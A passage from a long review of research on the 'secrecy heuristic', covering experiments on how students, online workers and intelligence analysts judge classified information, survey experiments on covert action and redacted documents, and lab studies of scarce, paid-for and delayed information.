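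The case that relying on secrecy was a mistake is strongest in the last two experiments, because participants had the full text and knew which office had produced it. But an undergraduate who knows little about Peru's air force may be unable to judge a memo about it, even after reading it closely.

Researchers could measure the mistake directly by giving participants the selective agency's figures and asking how likely one of its classified reports is to be accurate. Participants who answered 80 percent would be overestimating that likelihood by about 15 percentage points.

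### How far the results extend

All three experiments concerned American foreign policy, and two concerned the sale of fighter jets. The researchers seem to have chosen obscure subjects deliberately. Petréa Mitchell, who had read the whole paper, explained in the comments on Schneier's post that they expected people to already have attitudes on familiar topics. Using obscure subjects is a reasonable way to detect a small effect, but the effect may be weaker or absent when people know the subject or have strong opinions about it.

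The researchers applied their findings to the debate over the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A Pew poll found that most Americans thought it acceptable to track phone activity to investigate terrorism, and some commentators concluded that Americans cared little about privacy. The researchers suggested instead that the program's secrecy may have led people to assume that the information it gathered was valuable.

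Their experiments offer little support for this, because participants could see the information they were judging, whereas the public had no access to what the agency had collected. The poll also did not vary secrecy, so it can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of fear of terrorism or trust in the government. One commenter offered the simpler explanation that people may want surveillance to be secret because its targets will then be less careful. A person can hold that view without believing that secret information is especially accurate. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick used survey experiments to study attitudes to covert action, which is a separate question from how people judge secret information.

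The samples were narrow as well. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values shape beliefs about risk and policy, warned in July 2013 that some Mechanical Turk workers in studies limited to US residents live elsewhere. If Experiment 1 included such workers, it would be a poorer guide to American opinion, but their presence alone would not explain the difference between the two groups, as long as the researchers assigned people to them at random.

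Small samples are a bigger problem. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman's complaint that psychology journals were publishing weak papers that generalized from Mechanical Turk workers and college students. Gelman argued that with small enough samples, any statistically significant finding will be noise. He was not discussing the secrecy paper, and his description would be too harsh for it, because three significant results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance unless the researchers ran other experiments they didn't report.

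However, small samples tend to exaggerate effects. If Experiment 3 had two groups of 25, a difference between them had to be at least 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would have reached that threshold less than one time in five, and when it did, the measured effect would have been about 1.9 times the true effect or more.

### The missing replications

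Researchers would usually address this by repeating the experiments with more people, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of the three. Van Boven (2026) lists the 2014 paper among his publications but no later study of how people judge secret information. Later researchers have tested intelligence analysts, but with different materials and tasks, so their results can't confirm the original figures for students and the general public.

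Another finding about secrecy shows why this matters. Psychologists had reported that people who recalled a big secret judged hills to be steeper than did people who recalled a small one, as though the secret were a physical weight. FORRT's *The physical burdens of secrecy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the work. Both failed, and the second had more statistical power than the original. Those failures concern the burden of keeping a secret, so they are not evidence against the secrecy heuristic, but they do show that a published finding can fail to replicate.

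A single failed replication of the jet memo experiment would not prove much either. If the true effect is what the researchers found, half a point on the 11-point scale, another experiment with 56 students would produce a statistically significant result only about six times in ten. Raising that to eight times in ten would take about 84 students. An experiment like the third, in which each person reads only one memo, would need about 350 participants to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations eight times in ten.

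## Experiments with intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts have more reason than students or online workers to ignore a secrecy marking. They see these markings every day, and many of the raw reports they read also carry separate quality ratings. By studying analysts, researchers can test whether secrecy still influences people who have a better guide to accuracy.

### Rating the source and the information

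NATO's rating system, known as the Admiralty Code, goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. An evaluator gives each raw report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
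| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter sums up the source's record. The number describes how likely the information is to be true, which depends largely on whether independent sources confirm it. Suppose a trusted informant reports that a tank battalion has moved to the border, and no other source mentions it. An evaluator might rate the report A3, meaning the source is completely reliable but the information is only possibly true.

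Evaluators use F for a source they have never used before, and 6 for information so new that they have nothing to compare it with. These ratings come last in the table, but they are not the worst.

Evaluators are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently. In earlier research reviewed by Kelly and colleagues, evaluators usually chose matching pairs, such as A1 or B2, and may have used the source's reliability to judge whether the information was true. An analyst who reads A1 as two separate reasons for confidence may therefore count the source's record twice.

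The people who read the ratings are not very consistent either. In a 1975 experiment that Kelly and colleagues describe, US Army captains read reports with different ratings and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. In another task, they assigned a probability to each combination of ratings. In about a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the captain's choice or were the same for both camps. The ratings are a better guide to accuracy than a classification mark, but an analyst can't tell from them exactly how much to believe a report.

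### The NATO experiment

Mandel, Dhami, Weaver and Timms tested the secrecy heuristic on 44 British and American analysts and operators, as part of the NATO research group SAS-114. Participants judged the probability that information was accurate for every combination of letter and number at two classification levels (6 × 6 × 2 = 72). The researchers repeated ten items to see how consistently people answered, so each participant made 82 judgments.

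This design separates classification from the other two cues. At work, analysts may often see good ratings and high classification together, because the best sources may also need the most protection. In the experiment, a B2 rating appeared equally often at both classification levels, so any overall difference between the levels had to come from the classification.

The researchers predicted that analysts would be immune to the heuristic, but participants gave slightly higher probabilities to the more highly classified information. The effect was unrelated to experience, age or gender.

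Experience could still reduce reliance on secrecy somewhat, because with 44 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 in either direction would not be statistically significant. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the participants relied on secrecy less than untrained people would have, since all of them were professionals.

### Whether the analysts made a mistake

This experiment gives better grounds for calling the preference a mistake than the experiments by Travers and colleagues, because their participants had no independent rating of accuracy. The Admiralty Code's number is already a judgment of how likely the information is to be true. If the evaluator who assigned it knew everything that led officials to classify the report, the classification should give no further evidence of accuracy.

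The argument is weaker when the ratings give little information. A report rated F6 comes from an untried source and contains claims that nobody can check. Its reader knows little more than someone told only that a report is classified, who has reason to use even a weak sign of quality. An effect of secrecy confined to F6 reports might therefore be reasonable, but an equal effect on A1 reports would be hard to defend. An average across all 36 pairs of ratings doesn't show which reports the effect came from.

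Analysts also have some reason to doubt the ratings, because evaluators assign them loosely. An analyst who suspects that a "3" was a hasty guess could reasonably give other cues a little weight.

Participants saw both classification levels, so they could probably guess that the researchers were interested in classification. Professionals who want to look objective might then deliberately ignore it, which would hide part of the effect. Others might assume that classification mattered because the researchers kept changing it, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers could avoid both problems by showing each participant only one level.

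### How large the effect was

The researchers' slides report an effect size of *d* = 0.3. How to interpret it depends on which difference and which standard deviation they used. The most natural reading is that they calculated the difference between each participant's average judgments at the two classification levels, then divided the mean of those differences by the standard deviation of the differences.

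On that reading, the effect is about the same size as the 0.31 calculated earlier for the Colorado students, and about six in ten analysts would have leaned toward the more highly classified information. The estimate is also imprecise, because there were only 44 participants. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.6, so the result is only just distinguishable from no effect.

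The figure doesn't show how many percentage points the classification added. If the standard deviation of the differences was 10 points, an effect of 0.3 would be 3 points, enough to raise a judgment from 60 percent to 63. If the standard deviation was 4 points, the effect would be only 1.2 points.

A shift from 60 to 63 percent means treating classification as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. That is less than the selective agency's 1.25, but more than 1, the correct ratio when the ratings already include everything relevant.

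An effect of a few points would also be hard to notice in any single judgment, because analysts often give different answers to the same question. Suppose an analyst's judgments of the same pair of ratings at the two levels typically differ by 10 points by chance. Averaging 36 such differences reduces the random part to less than 2 points, so an experiment can detect a preference that neither the analyst nor a supervisor would notice in everyday work.

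### Published experiments on the same ratings

*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which analysts judged the accuracy of information from the same kinds of ratings. The paper covers secrecy, but Kelly and colleagues, three of whom also worked on it, summarize only its results for reliability and credibility. Because they give no results for classification, their summary neither confirms nor contradicts the NATO result.

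Mandel and Dhami worked on both projects, and some of the same analysts may have taken part in both. If so, the two sets of results are not independent. The published experiments were also small, with 57 participants in total, about as many as in the jet memo experiment. Failing to find an effect of 0.3 in samples this small would be weak evidence that there is none.

In their 2023 paper, Mandel and colleagues mainly studied what analysts do when the two ratings disagree, as in A5, where a completely reliable source provides improbable information. They found that analysts answered such items less consistently when they saw them again. This matters for the secrecy heuristic because people who can't reconcile two cues may turn to a third, and a classification mark would be an obvious choice.

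However, the finding may come from how the researchers scored consistency. Their measure tends to show less error when both judgments are near 0 or 100 percent, and matching ratings such as A1 and E5 produce such judgments. Kelly and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a measure that doesn't favor extreme judgments. Analysts then appeared most consistent when the ratings disagreed moderately, as in A3 or C1, and least consistent when they agreed. Comparing items with similar average judgments gave the original idea some support, but only one of the two tests was statistically significant. It remains unclear whether conflicting ratings make analysts less consistent, let alone whether they make analysts rely more on secrecy.

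### What Kelly and colleagues can show

Kelly and colleagues told all the analysts in their experiments, 52 Canadian and 22 British, that every piece of information was Top Secret. The nonexperts used the same materials. The label may have raised everyone's ratings, but the experiments can't test for this secrecy heuristic because no group saw a different label.

Their results also show that the effect of each rating depends on what participants are asked to judge. Participants saw only a pair of ratings for each piece of information, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to judge its accuracy, informativeness and trustworthiness, and how likely they would be to use it. The source's reliability had its largest effect on trustworthiness, while the credibility rating had its largest effect on accuracy. In one comparison, the analysts judged A5 information more trustworthy than E1 information but less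 likely to be accurate.

If people take a high classification as a sign of a well-placed source, it should raise their ratings of trustworthiness more than their ratings of accuracy. The NATO researchers asked only about accuracy, so they could have missed a larger effect on trust.

Accuracy was still a sensible choice for the NATO experiment. For all four pairs of ratings that Kelly and colleagues examined, analysts who thought the information more accurate also said they were more likely to use it. Trustworthiness did not predict analysts' intended use once the researchers accounted for the other ratings. If secrecy makes information seem more accurate, it may also make analysts more likely to use it, although this correlation doesn't prove that one judgment causes the other.

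### Secrecy compared with the ratings

The same experiments help to put the NATO effect in proportion. Kelly and colleagues compared the best and worst ratings on each scale, leaving out F and 6. Their test statistics allow a rough calculation of effect sizes of the same kind as the NATO figure, if the natural reading of that figure is right. For a comparison between two levels that every participant sees, the effect size is approximately

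*d* = √(*F* / *n*)

where *F* is the test statistic and *n* is the number of participants. For source reliability among analysts, *F* was 562.06, so *d* is √(562.06/74), or about 2.8.

| Comparison | Participants | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower classification | 44 analysts and operators (NATO experiment) | 0.3 |
| Source rated A or E | 74 analysts (Kelly and colleagues) | 2.8 |
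| Information rated 1 or 5 | 74 analysts (Kelly and colleagues) | 2.6 |
| Source rated A or E | 175 nonexperts (Kelly and colleagues) | 1.5 |
| Information rated 1 or 5 | 175 nonexperts (Kelly and colleagues) | 1.5 |

For analysts, the effect of each rating is about nine times that of classification. The comparison is only approximate, because the experiments used different people and the effects for the ratings combine all four questions. The classification effect is also the difference between two levels, while each rating effect is the difference between the best and worst ratings. Moving from A to B would matter less than moving from A to E, so classification might look less trivial compared with a single step in rating.

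These effect sizes depend on how much people agree as well as on how far their judgments move. For example, if a better source raises judgments by 42 points on average and the standard deviation of that increase is 15 points, the effect size is 2.8. If classification raises them by 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 5, the effect size is 0.3. The effect of reliability would then be 28 times as large in percentage points, even though its effect size is only about nine times as large. The real ratio in percentage points could be higher or lower than nine.

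The smaller effects among nonexperts could mean that the ratings moved their judgments less, or that nonexperts varied more in how they used the ratings. Either way, they seem to rely on the ratings less uniformly than analysts do. If secrecy affects both groups equally, it would influence nonexperts more, relative to the ratings, than it influences analysts, but the NATO researchers did not test nonexperts.

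For analysts, a high classification is therefore very unlikely to make a bad report look like a good one. The danger is greater when an analyst combines many reports. Suppose five secret reports support a claim and together justify a probability of 60 percent. An analyst who also treats each report's classification as separate evidence, with a ratio of 1.14, would multiply the odds by 1.14 five times and reach about 74 percent.

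The errors would cancel out if the analyst also had five equally secret reports against the claim, but they add up when the evidence is secret on one side and public on the other. Even a small preference for secrecy could therefore matter to an analyst weighing an agency's own reporting against open-source information.

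## Survey experiments on support for decisions made in secret

People who give extra weight to classified reports may still object to secret wars and treaties. Citizens more often have to judge secret government actions than secret information, and political scientists have studied their attitudes toward these actions with survey experiments.

### What a survey experiment adds to a poll

Myrick describes an ordinary 2012 poll that asked 1,000 American adults the same question about how far the United States should go to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Covert action had less support than open military action. People may have strongly disliked the secrecy, but they may also have thought that covert action would fail or involve unsavory methods.

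A survey experiment separates these reasons by randomly giving people different versions of a short story. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and trust in government. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in wording must be the cause. The story can also include the result of the government's action, so respondents don't have to guess it.

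Respondents in these experiments react to a few sentences about an unnamed country, without the weeks of news coverage and guidance from party leaders that can accompany a real decision. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect in real politics than to its size.

### Covert operations

Myrick ran three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 adults chosen to resemble the US population. Every respondent read two stories in random order, one about a repressive dictator and one about a civil war that threatened to spread. In one story the government told the American public about its operation, and in the other it kept the operation "completely secret." Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning that no Americans had died, that many civilians had, and that the operation had either succeeded or failed.

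The basic experiment also varied whether the United States sent money and weapons or a small military force. In another experiment, some respondents read that more than 80 percent of Americans opposed interfering. In the remaining experiment, the story about the secret operation said that military experts agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
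|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or troops | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secrecy with no advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Secrecy lowered approval in all three. Before respondents knew the outcome, it reduced approval of the government by between 10 and 15 percent of the scale's range. Respondents may have assumed that a secret operation rested on better intelligence, but this did not outweigh whatever they disliked about it.

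Whether an operation succeeded mattered more than whether it was secret. In the basic experiment, secret operations that succeeded had an average rating of 4.18, a full point above open operations that failed. Myrick concluded that Americans are more than willing to trade secrecy for success. That is a little strong, because successful secret operations averaged between 3.98 and 4.20 across the three experiments, which is about neutral on a scale with a midpoint of 4. People may have been neutral because so many civilians had died.

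People objected less to secrecy once they knew the outcome, probably because a dictator's fall and a large number of civilian deaths mattered more to them than whether the public had known about the operation. They may also have expected secret operations to fail, so that learning the result corrected them, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. In the basic experiment, the objection fell by 0.45 points. Since success was worth 1.2 points, respondents would have had to believe that secrecy lowered the chance of success by about 37 percentage points to explain the whole drop. The objection also fell by 0.35 points in the experiment where respondents had read that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome.

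Asking people twice might also have drawn their attention to the outcome. To check, Myrick repeated the basic experiment with another 1,000 adults, who gave only one rating, at the end. Secrecy affected their ratings even less.

Two of Myrick's predictions failed. People did not object more to secrecy when the government sent troops instead of weapons, and in the basic experiment they objected less. Reading that most Americans opposed the operation lowered approval by about 0.3 points, but it didn't make secrecy any more objectionable. Acting in secret against the public's wishes would seem to be the clearest offense against democratic accountability, so this result suggests that many respondents' objection to secrecy was not mainly about consent.

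### When people accept a reason for secrecy

People objected to secrecy most when it had no military purpose. Before they knew the outcome, the objection was 0.89 points in that experiment and 0.60 in the basic one, a difference too large to put down to chance. So about a third of the larger objection disappears when people can suppose that secrecy might help. Part of that third may be a reaction to the government ignoring its own experts, which the story mentioned together with the lack of a military purpose.

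*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) reports a survey experiment on US adults. In the scenarios, the government negotiated a security or economic agreement in secret and gave a randomly chosen justification for the secrecy. Respondents generally disliked secret negotiations. They found secrecy more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

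This fits the disclosure models, in which officials' silence deserves more suspicion when they are free to speak than when they have a duty of secrecy. However, the experiment measured what respondents thought was permissible, not what they thought the government was hiding.

In practice, however, governments choose which reason to give. Few would admit to negotiating in secret to avoid criticism from voters, and those doing so could say they were protecting sensitive information instead. The public would then have to judge that claim without seeing the information, the same difficulty it had with the original secret.

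Maxey and Butler (2025), in *Documents and democracy*, ran survey experiments that varied the type of document the government had classified and whether the White House had handled top secret documents correctly. Respondents generally tolerated secrecy, but mishandling reduced their confidence in American democracy as a whole, beyond any damage to the president. People who tolerate secrecy because they think officials are protecting something important may feel cheated when those officials are careless.

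### Reassurance from unnamed officials

Myrick's respondents learned for certain whether an operation had worked. Outside an experiment, citizens often depend on the government for that information, which may come from officials who won't give their names. *Unnamed but Reassuring* reports two survey experiments on such messages, using nationally representative samples. Messages from anonymous officials increased support for covert action compared with messages that people could attribute to a source. The effect came from what people inferred about the policy's success, and it did not depend on the politics of the official or the audience.

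It is odd that leaving the source unnamed should help, because named officials risk their reputations if they are wrong and anonymous ones risk much less. But people may assume that a named official has a duty to defend the policy, while an anonymous one is revealing something true. That would be close to the secrecy heuristic. The finding about inferred success is consistent with this, but people could also infer success in other ways. For example, they might think officials brag about secret operations only when those operations succeed.

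Myrick's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a message could raise approval. Suppose that approval is 1.2 points higher when people are certain of success than when they are certain of failure, and that a reassuring message raises their estimate of the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. Approval would then rise by 0.3 points, half of the drop that secrecy caused in the basic experiment before people knew the outcome. To offset the whole drop, the message would have to raise their estimate from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent.

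Banka and Adam Quinn (2018) also used the term "quasi-secrecy" for the longer-term partial secrecy around American targeted killings under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. They proposed that partial secrecy can help make a new practice acceptable, challenging the view that a government must argue for it openly. If they are right, people may gradually come to accept a secret policy without ever judging the evidence for it, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes would not detect this.

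### Documents with black boxes

Governments often redact secret documents, or cover parts of the text, before releasing them. Readers can see some of the evidence and know that officials are withholding the rest. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) tested whether this makes people suspicious.

The experiment concerned TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapor had ignited in a tank, but some people believe that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and that the government covered it up. In spring 2014, the researchers recruited 2,524 people through Mechanical Turk and gave them a short article describing both accounts. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. Another read the same documents with black rectangles added over blank space,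 so that text appeared to be redacted but none was. A control group read old recipes instead.

Everyone then answered five questions about the crash. The researchers averaged each person's answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher scores meant stronger belief in a conspiracy, and counted people above the midpoint as believers.

| What people read | Average conspiracy belief | Share of believers |
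|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |
| The same documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% |

The clean documents lowered the average by 0.28 points, while the redacted ones lowered it by only 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. Redaction therefore removed about 70 percent of the documents' effect. The redacted documents did not make people more suspicious than reading nothing about the investigation would have, but they did very little to reduce suspicion. Both groups spent nearly five minutes on the documents, so readers had not skipped the redacted ones.

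The effect is small, at 0.15 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues expected redactions to do more harm in real life, where they cover actual text and make the rest harder to follow. They also expected a larger effect on people inclined to believe in conspiracies but found no reliable sign of one, so suspicion of redactions does not seem to be limited to such people.

In a second experiment, readers of the redacted documents also read that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. Their conspiracy beliefs were again higher than those of people who read the clean documents, though this time both versions lowered these beliefs compared with the recipes. We can't tell how much the explanation helped, because everyone who saw the redactions also received it. But it did not remove the suspicion, even though protecting sensitive information was one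 of the reasons that made secret negotiations more acceptable to people in Myrick's study.

These results don't necessarily contradict the jet memo experiment, in which a mark of secrecy made a document look better. The stamp on the memo meant that students were reading something once hidden from people like them, while the black boxes meant that officials were still hiding something. If people believe that governments hide their best information, the secrecy heuristic itself could make them think better of the stamped memo but trust the visible text of a redacted document less, because the most important evidence would seem to be under the boxes. The redaction experiment didn't test this, since it measured what people believed about the crash and not how good they thought the documents were.

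### Declassified intelligence

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration publicly disclosed intelligence about Russian plans, hoping to deter or disrupt the attack. It later disclosed other intelligence, including some on Chinese pressure against Taiwan. According to TIME, intelligence officials at the National Security Council sent requests to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which agreed on wording with the people who had produced the secrets. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that intelligence professionals made the final decision on each item.

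Their veto protects sources and may stop the White House from exaggerating a particular report. It does less to prevent selective release, because the president's own staff made the requests and could ask only for reports that helped their case. The public also sees only the agreed wording, not the intercepted call or informant's report behind it. Most of the evidence behind this kind of declassified intelligence therefore remains unseen.

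None of the experiments described above varied whether a government backed a claim with declassified intelligence. The claim's secret origin might make it more convincing, as the stamp did for the memo, but the details that officials still withhold might make it less convincing, as the black boxes did. The warnings about Ukraine can't resolve this, because Russia then invaded, which gave people a much better reason than secrecy to trust American intelligence more.

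Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argued in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that private organizations with access to satellite images can act as alternative sources of information and verify what governments say. This works better for tanks massing near a border than for a leader's decision to use them, which satellites can't photograph. The public depends most on the government's word about such decisions.

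### Judging the document, the act and the claim

Suppose a voter learns that the president, acting on a classified report, secretly armed rebels abroad. The voter may think the report is probably accurate, object to the secret operation, and doubt that the president has described the report honestly. These opinions are consistent because the first is about the quality of the report, the second about how a government should behave, and the third about the president's honesty.

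People's objection to secret conduct and their belief that secret decisions rest on better information can offset one another in a single rating. Myrick found that secrecy lowered approval by 0.60 points in the basic experiment. This could be a pure objection of 0.60 points or, for example, an objection of 0.80 partly offset by a gain of 0.20 from the belief in better information. The second possibility would fit the results of Travers and colleagues, who found that people thought a council's decision wiser when it used information they believed had been secret. However, that experiment varied whether the information was secret, not whether the council acted in secret. Myrick's results are therefore not evidence against the secrecy heuristic, and general support for secret information would not show that people accept secret conduct, such as a covert war or unpublished rules for AI models.

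These studies also don't show whether the people who value secret information most mind secret conduct least, since none reports both attitudes for the same respondents. An experiment that did so would also need to separate the secrecy of the evidence from the secrecy of the act. For example, a president could arm rebels openly or covertly, and could base either decision on a classified report or a newspaper story. If the secrecy heuristic affects support for policy, people should support either decision more when it is based on the classified report, even if they dislike covert operations.

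## Laboratory studies of scarce, paid-for and withheld information

A secret report is usually scarce, expensive to obtain and deliberately withheld from most people. Each of these features might make people value information more, even if they had no beliefs about secrets. Psychologists and economists have studied the features separately, using speeches, history quizzes, loan applications and films. None of these studies varied a government secrecy label, so they can show that a possible cause of the secrecy heuristic exists, but not that it affects how people read classified memos.

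People may also give information more weight without thinking it more likely to be true. For example, someone might follow a consultant's advice because it was expensive, even if they trust it no more than a friend's. This kind of effect can explain why secret information influences decisions, but not why people rate it as more accurate.

### Scarcity and censorship

In 1968, the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed commodity theory, which holds that people value a useful thing more when it is harder to get. Brock applied this to messages as well as goods. A thing may be hard to get because few copies exist, it is expensive, somebody restricts who can have it, or it takes a long time to arrive, and all four are often true of a Top Secret report.

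The theory is about how much people want a message. It can explain the secrecy heuristic only if wanting a message also makes people more likely to believe it.

In experiments on censorship in the 1970s, Stephen Worchel and colleagues told students that a speech they expected to hear had been censored. The students then wanted to hear it more, and their opinions tended to move toward the speaker's position, even though they had heard none of the arguments.

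The usual explanation is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away. Students who resent a ban may side with the speaker in protest. Reactance can't explain why the Colorado students preferred the stamped memo, because they were free to read all of it. Students may instead infer from a ban that the argument is strong, because nobody would bother to suppress a weak one. That inference would be very close to the secrecy heuristic.

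Official secrecy also differs from censorship because a censor usually opposes the speaker, while a government that cites classified intelligence usually wants the public to accept it. People who resent a censor can show it by agreeing with the censored speech. People who resent being shut out by official secrecy may instead believe the government less, as may have happened with the black boxes in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues.

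### Facts that only one person knows

Groups tend to neglect a fact that only one member knows. If scarcity alone made information seem better, we would expect them to pay special attention to it.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, A and B. All three know the same two points in B's favor, and each also knows a different point in A's favor. Together they have three points for A and two for B, so A is the better choice if the points matter equally. But each person starts with two points for B and one for A, so each prefers B. The group will discover that A is better only if its members share what they alone know.

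Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985. In their work and later studies, groups rarely found the better option, and they spent far more time on facts that everyone already had than on facts that only some members had. Groups neglected the unshared facts more when they were trying to reach agreement than when they were trying to find a correct answer.

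Chance explains part of this. If each of the three people has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), while a fact known to only one has a 40 percent chance. Social pressure seems to add to the problem, since later researchers found that people make a better impression when they mention things their listeners already know.

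These findings are compatible with the secrecy heuristic because a fact that only one person knows is not necessarily a secret. It may be little known by accident, like the burst water main. The person who knows it may not realize that nobody else does, and the others have no sign that anyone wanted to protect it. Hidden-profile experiments also mainly show which facts people discuss, whereas the heuristic concerns how people judge a fact they believe is secret. An analyst could overrate a Top Secret cable but not mention it in a meeting because some of the people there lack clearance.

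The hidden-profile results count against the idea that people automatically value information more when few others have it. If scarcity matters, people probably have to know that the information is scarce, and they may respond mainly to the fact that someone made it scarce.

### Paying for advice

Spying is expensive, and people may rely on intelligence more for that reason. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, tested whether people use advice more when it costs money but is no better than free advice. Participants guessed the dates of events in American history, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and earned money for accurate answers. They then answered the questions again with advice, which was another person's guess at each date. Gino told them how she had chosen the advice and that paying for it did not make it better.

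She measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In the first experiment, with 73 students, the average weight was 0.46 for free advice and 0.72 for advice that cost $4 for a set of 15 answers. At these averages, a student who first guessed 1950 and was then advised 1970 would move to about 1959 if the advice was free and about 1964 if it was paid for.

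The 41 students who bought the advice might have been the ones who needed it most, but they gave free advice a weight of only about 0.41. In another experiment, 88 people received both kinds of advice whether they wanted it or not, and they gave paid advice a weight of 0.62 and free advice a weight of 0.42.

Unlike the 2014 experiments on secrecy, this design has a standard for judging whether people gave advice the right weight. Advisers and participants were equally well informed on average, so the best weight for advice was about 0.5. Participants gave free advice slightly too little weight and paid advice too much.

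Gino then looked for the reason in a study with 168 new participants. Eighty of them asked for advice, and a coin toss decided whether they had to pay for it. The price was $1 for some and $2 for others.

| Price if the coin toss went against them | Weight of advice when they paid | Weight when they got it free |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| $2 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Gino concluded that the cause was probably the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep using something they paid for to avoid feeling that they wasted their money. Another possible explanation is that people take a high price as a sign of quality, as they may do with secrecy. Gino found no support for this, because participants' ratings of the accuracy of each piece of advice did not predict how much they used it.

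That conclusion is too firm. The correlation between how accurate participants rated the advice and how much they used it was only 0.02. People normally rely more on advice they think is accurate, so this suggests that the ratings were a poor measure of what participants believed. The sunk-cost explanation also doesn't fit the right-hand column of the table well. The people in that column had paid nothing, yet they gave advice more weight when its price had been $2. They may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality, or the people willing to risk $2 may have been less sure of their own answers. With only 34 people in that column and a p-value of 0.081, the difference could also be chance.

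A Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a web page about the origin of the data in the 2008 paper, contains no statement from her. The results need independent replication more than most do, though this isn't evidence that the data are wrong.

Even if the findings on sunk costs are sound, they can't explain the results of the original secrecy experiments, because the participants paid nothing for the memos. Sunk costs are more likely to matter inside an agency, where officials who have spent years and risked lives to recruit a source may find it hard to set the source's reports aside.

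### Waiting for information

People can also spend time getting information. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, Bastardi and Shafir (1998) gave students decisions in which one fact was missing, to test whether the fact would influence people more if they had chosen to wait for it than if they had known it all along.

In one scenario, students played a loan officer who discovers that a promising applicant has not paid a debt. Of those told from the start that the debt was $5,000, 29 percent approved the loan. Others were told that it was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could find out which the next day. Three-quarters of them waited and learned that it was $5,000. In the end, 56 percent of the whole second group approved the loan.

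The direction of the effect depended on whether people had feared a larger debt or hoped for a smaller one. Among those who waited, 72 percent approved the $5,000 debt when the other possible amount was $25,000, but only 29 percent did when it was $1,000. Bastardi and Shafir suggested that people treat their own decision to wait as a sign that the answer matters, and then act on the answer.

Another scenario helps distinguish wanting the information from letting time pass. Students considered buying a CD player on sale when they might also have to pay $90 to repair an amplifier.

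| What students knew about the repair | Share who waited | Share who bought in the end |
|---|---|---|
| They had to pay $90 | No option to wait | 91% |
| They could wait to find out | 69% | 55% |
| They could wait because the stores were closed anyway | 70% | 77% |

Everyone who waited learned that they had to pay the $90. Purchases fell much further among students who had waited to find this out than among those who had waited because the stores were closed.

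The effect also appeared when real money was at stake. In a bargaining game with 133 students, each student was offered $2 out of $10 and could refuse, leaving both players with nothing. Of those who saw the offer immediately, 20 percent refused, compared with 35 percent of those who could wait to find out whether the offer was $2 or $5. A raffle with 45 students had a result in the same direction, but it is weak evidence because, judging by its percentages, only seven people waited.

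Shafir later found a similar pattern among dialysis nurses who considered donating a kidney to a relative. According to Princeton University, 65 percent were willing to donate after deciding to be tested for compatibility, compared with 44 percent of those who knew from the start that they were a match.

By the same logic, an official who requests a classified report and waits a week for it may give it more weight than if it had already been on the desk, without necessarily thinking it more accurate. In both versions of the loan scenario, the debt was known to be $5,000, but its effect on people's decisions differed. Waiting may therefore help explain why people give secrets more weight in decisions, but it doesn't explain why they rate them as more accurate.

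When Bastardi and Shafir let people wait to learn the size of the debt without naming any possible amounts, their decisions did not differ significantly from those of people who had known it all along. Waiting may therefore affect an official's decision more when the official asks whether a particular government ordered an attack than when the official asks for everything known about that government.

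### Silence from people who could speak

Participants in the studies by Gino and by Bastardi and Shafir eventually saw the information, but citizens who hear about secret evidence usually don't. Experiments on non-disclosure match these citizens' situation most closely, because they have to interpret someone's choice to withhold the evidence. In the disclosure models described earlier, when a sender is free to speak but stays silent, the audience infers that the information is unfavorable to the sender.

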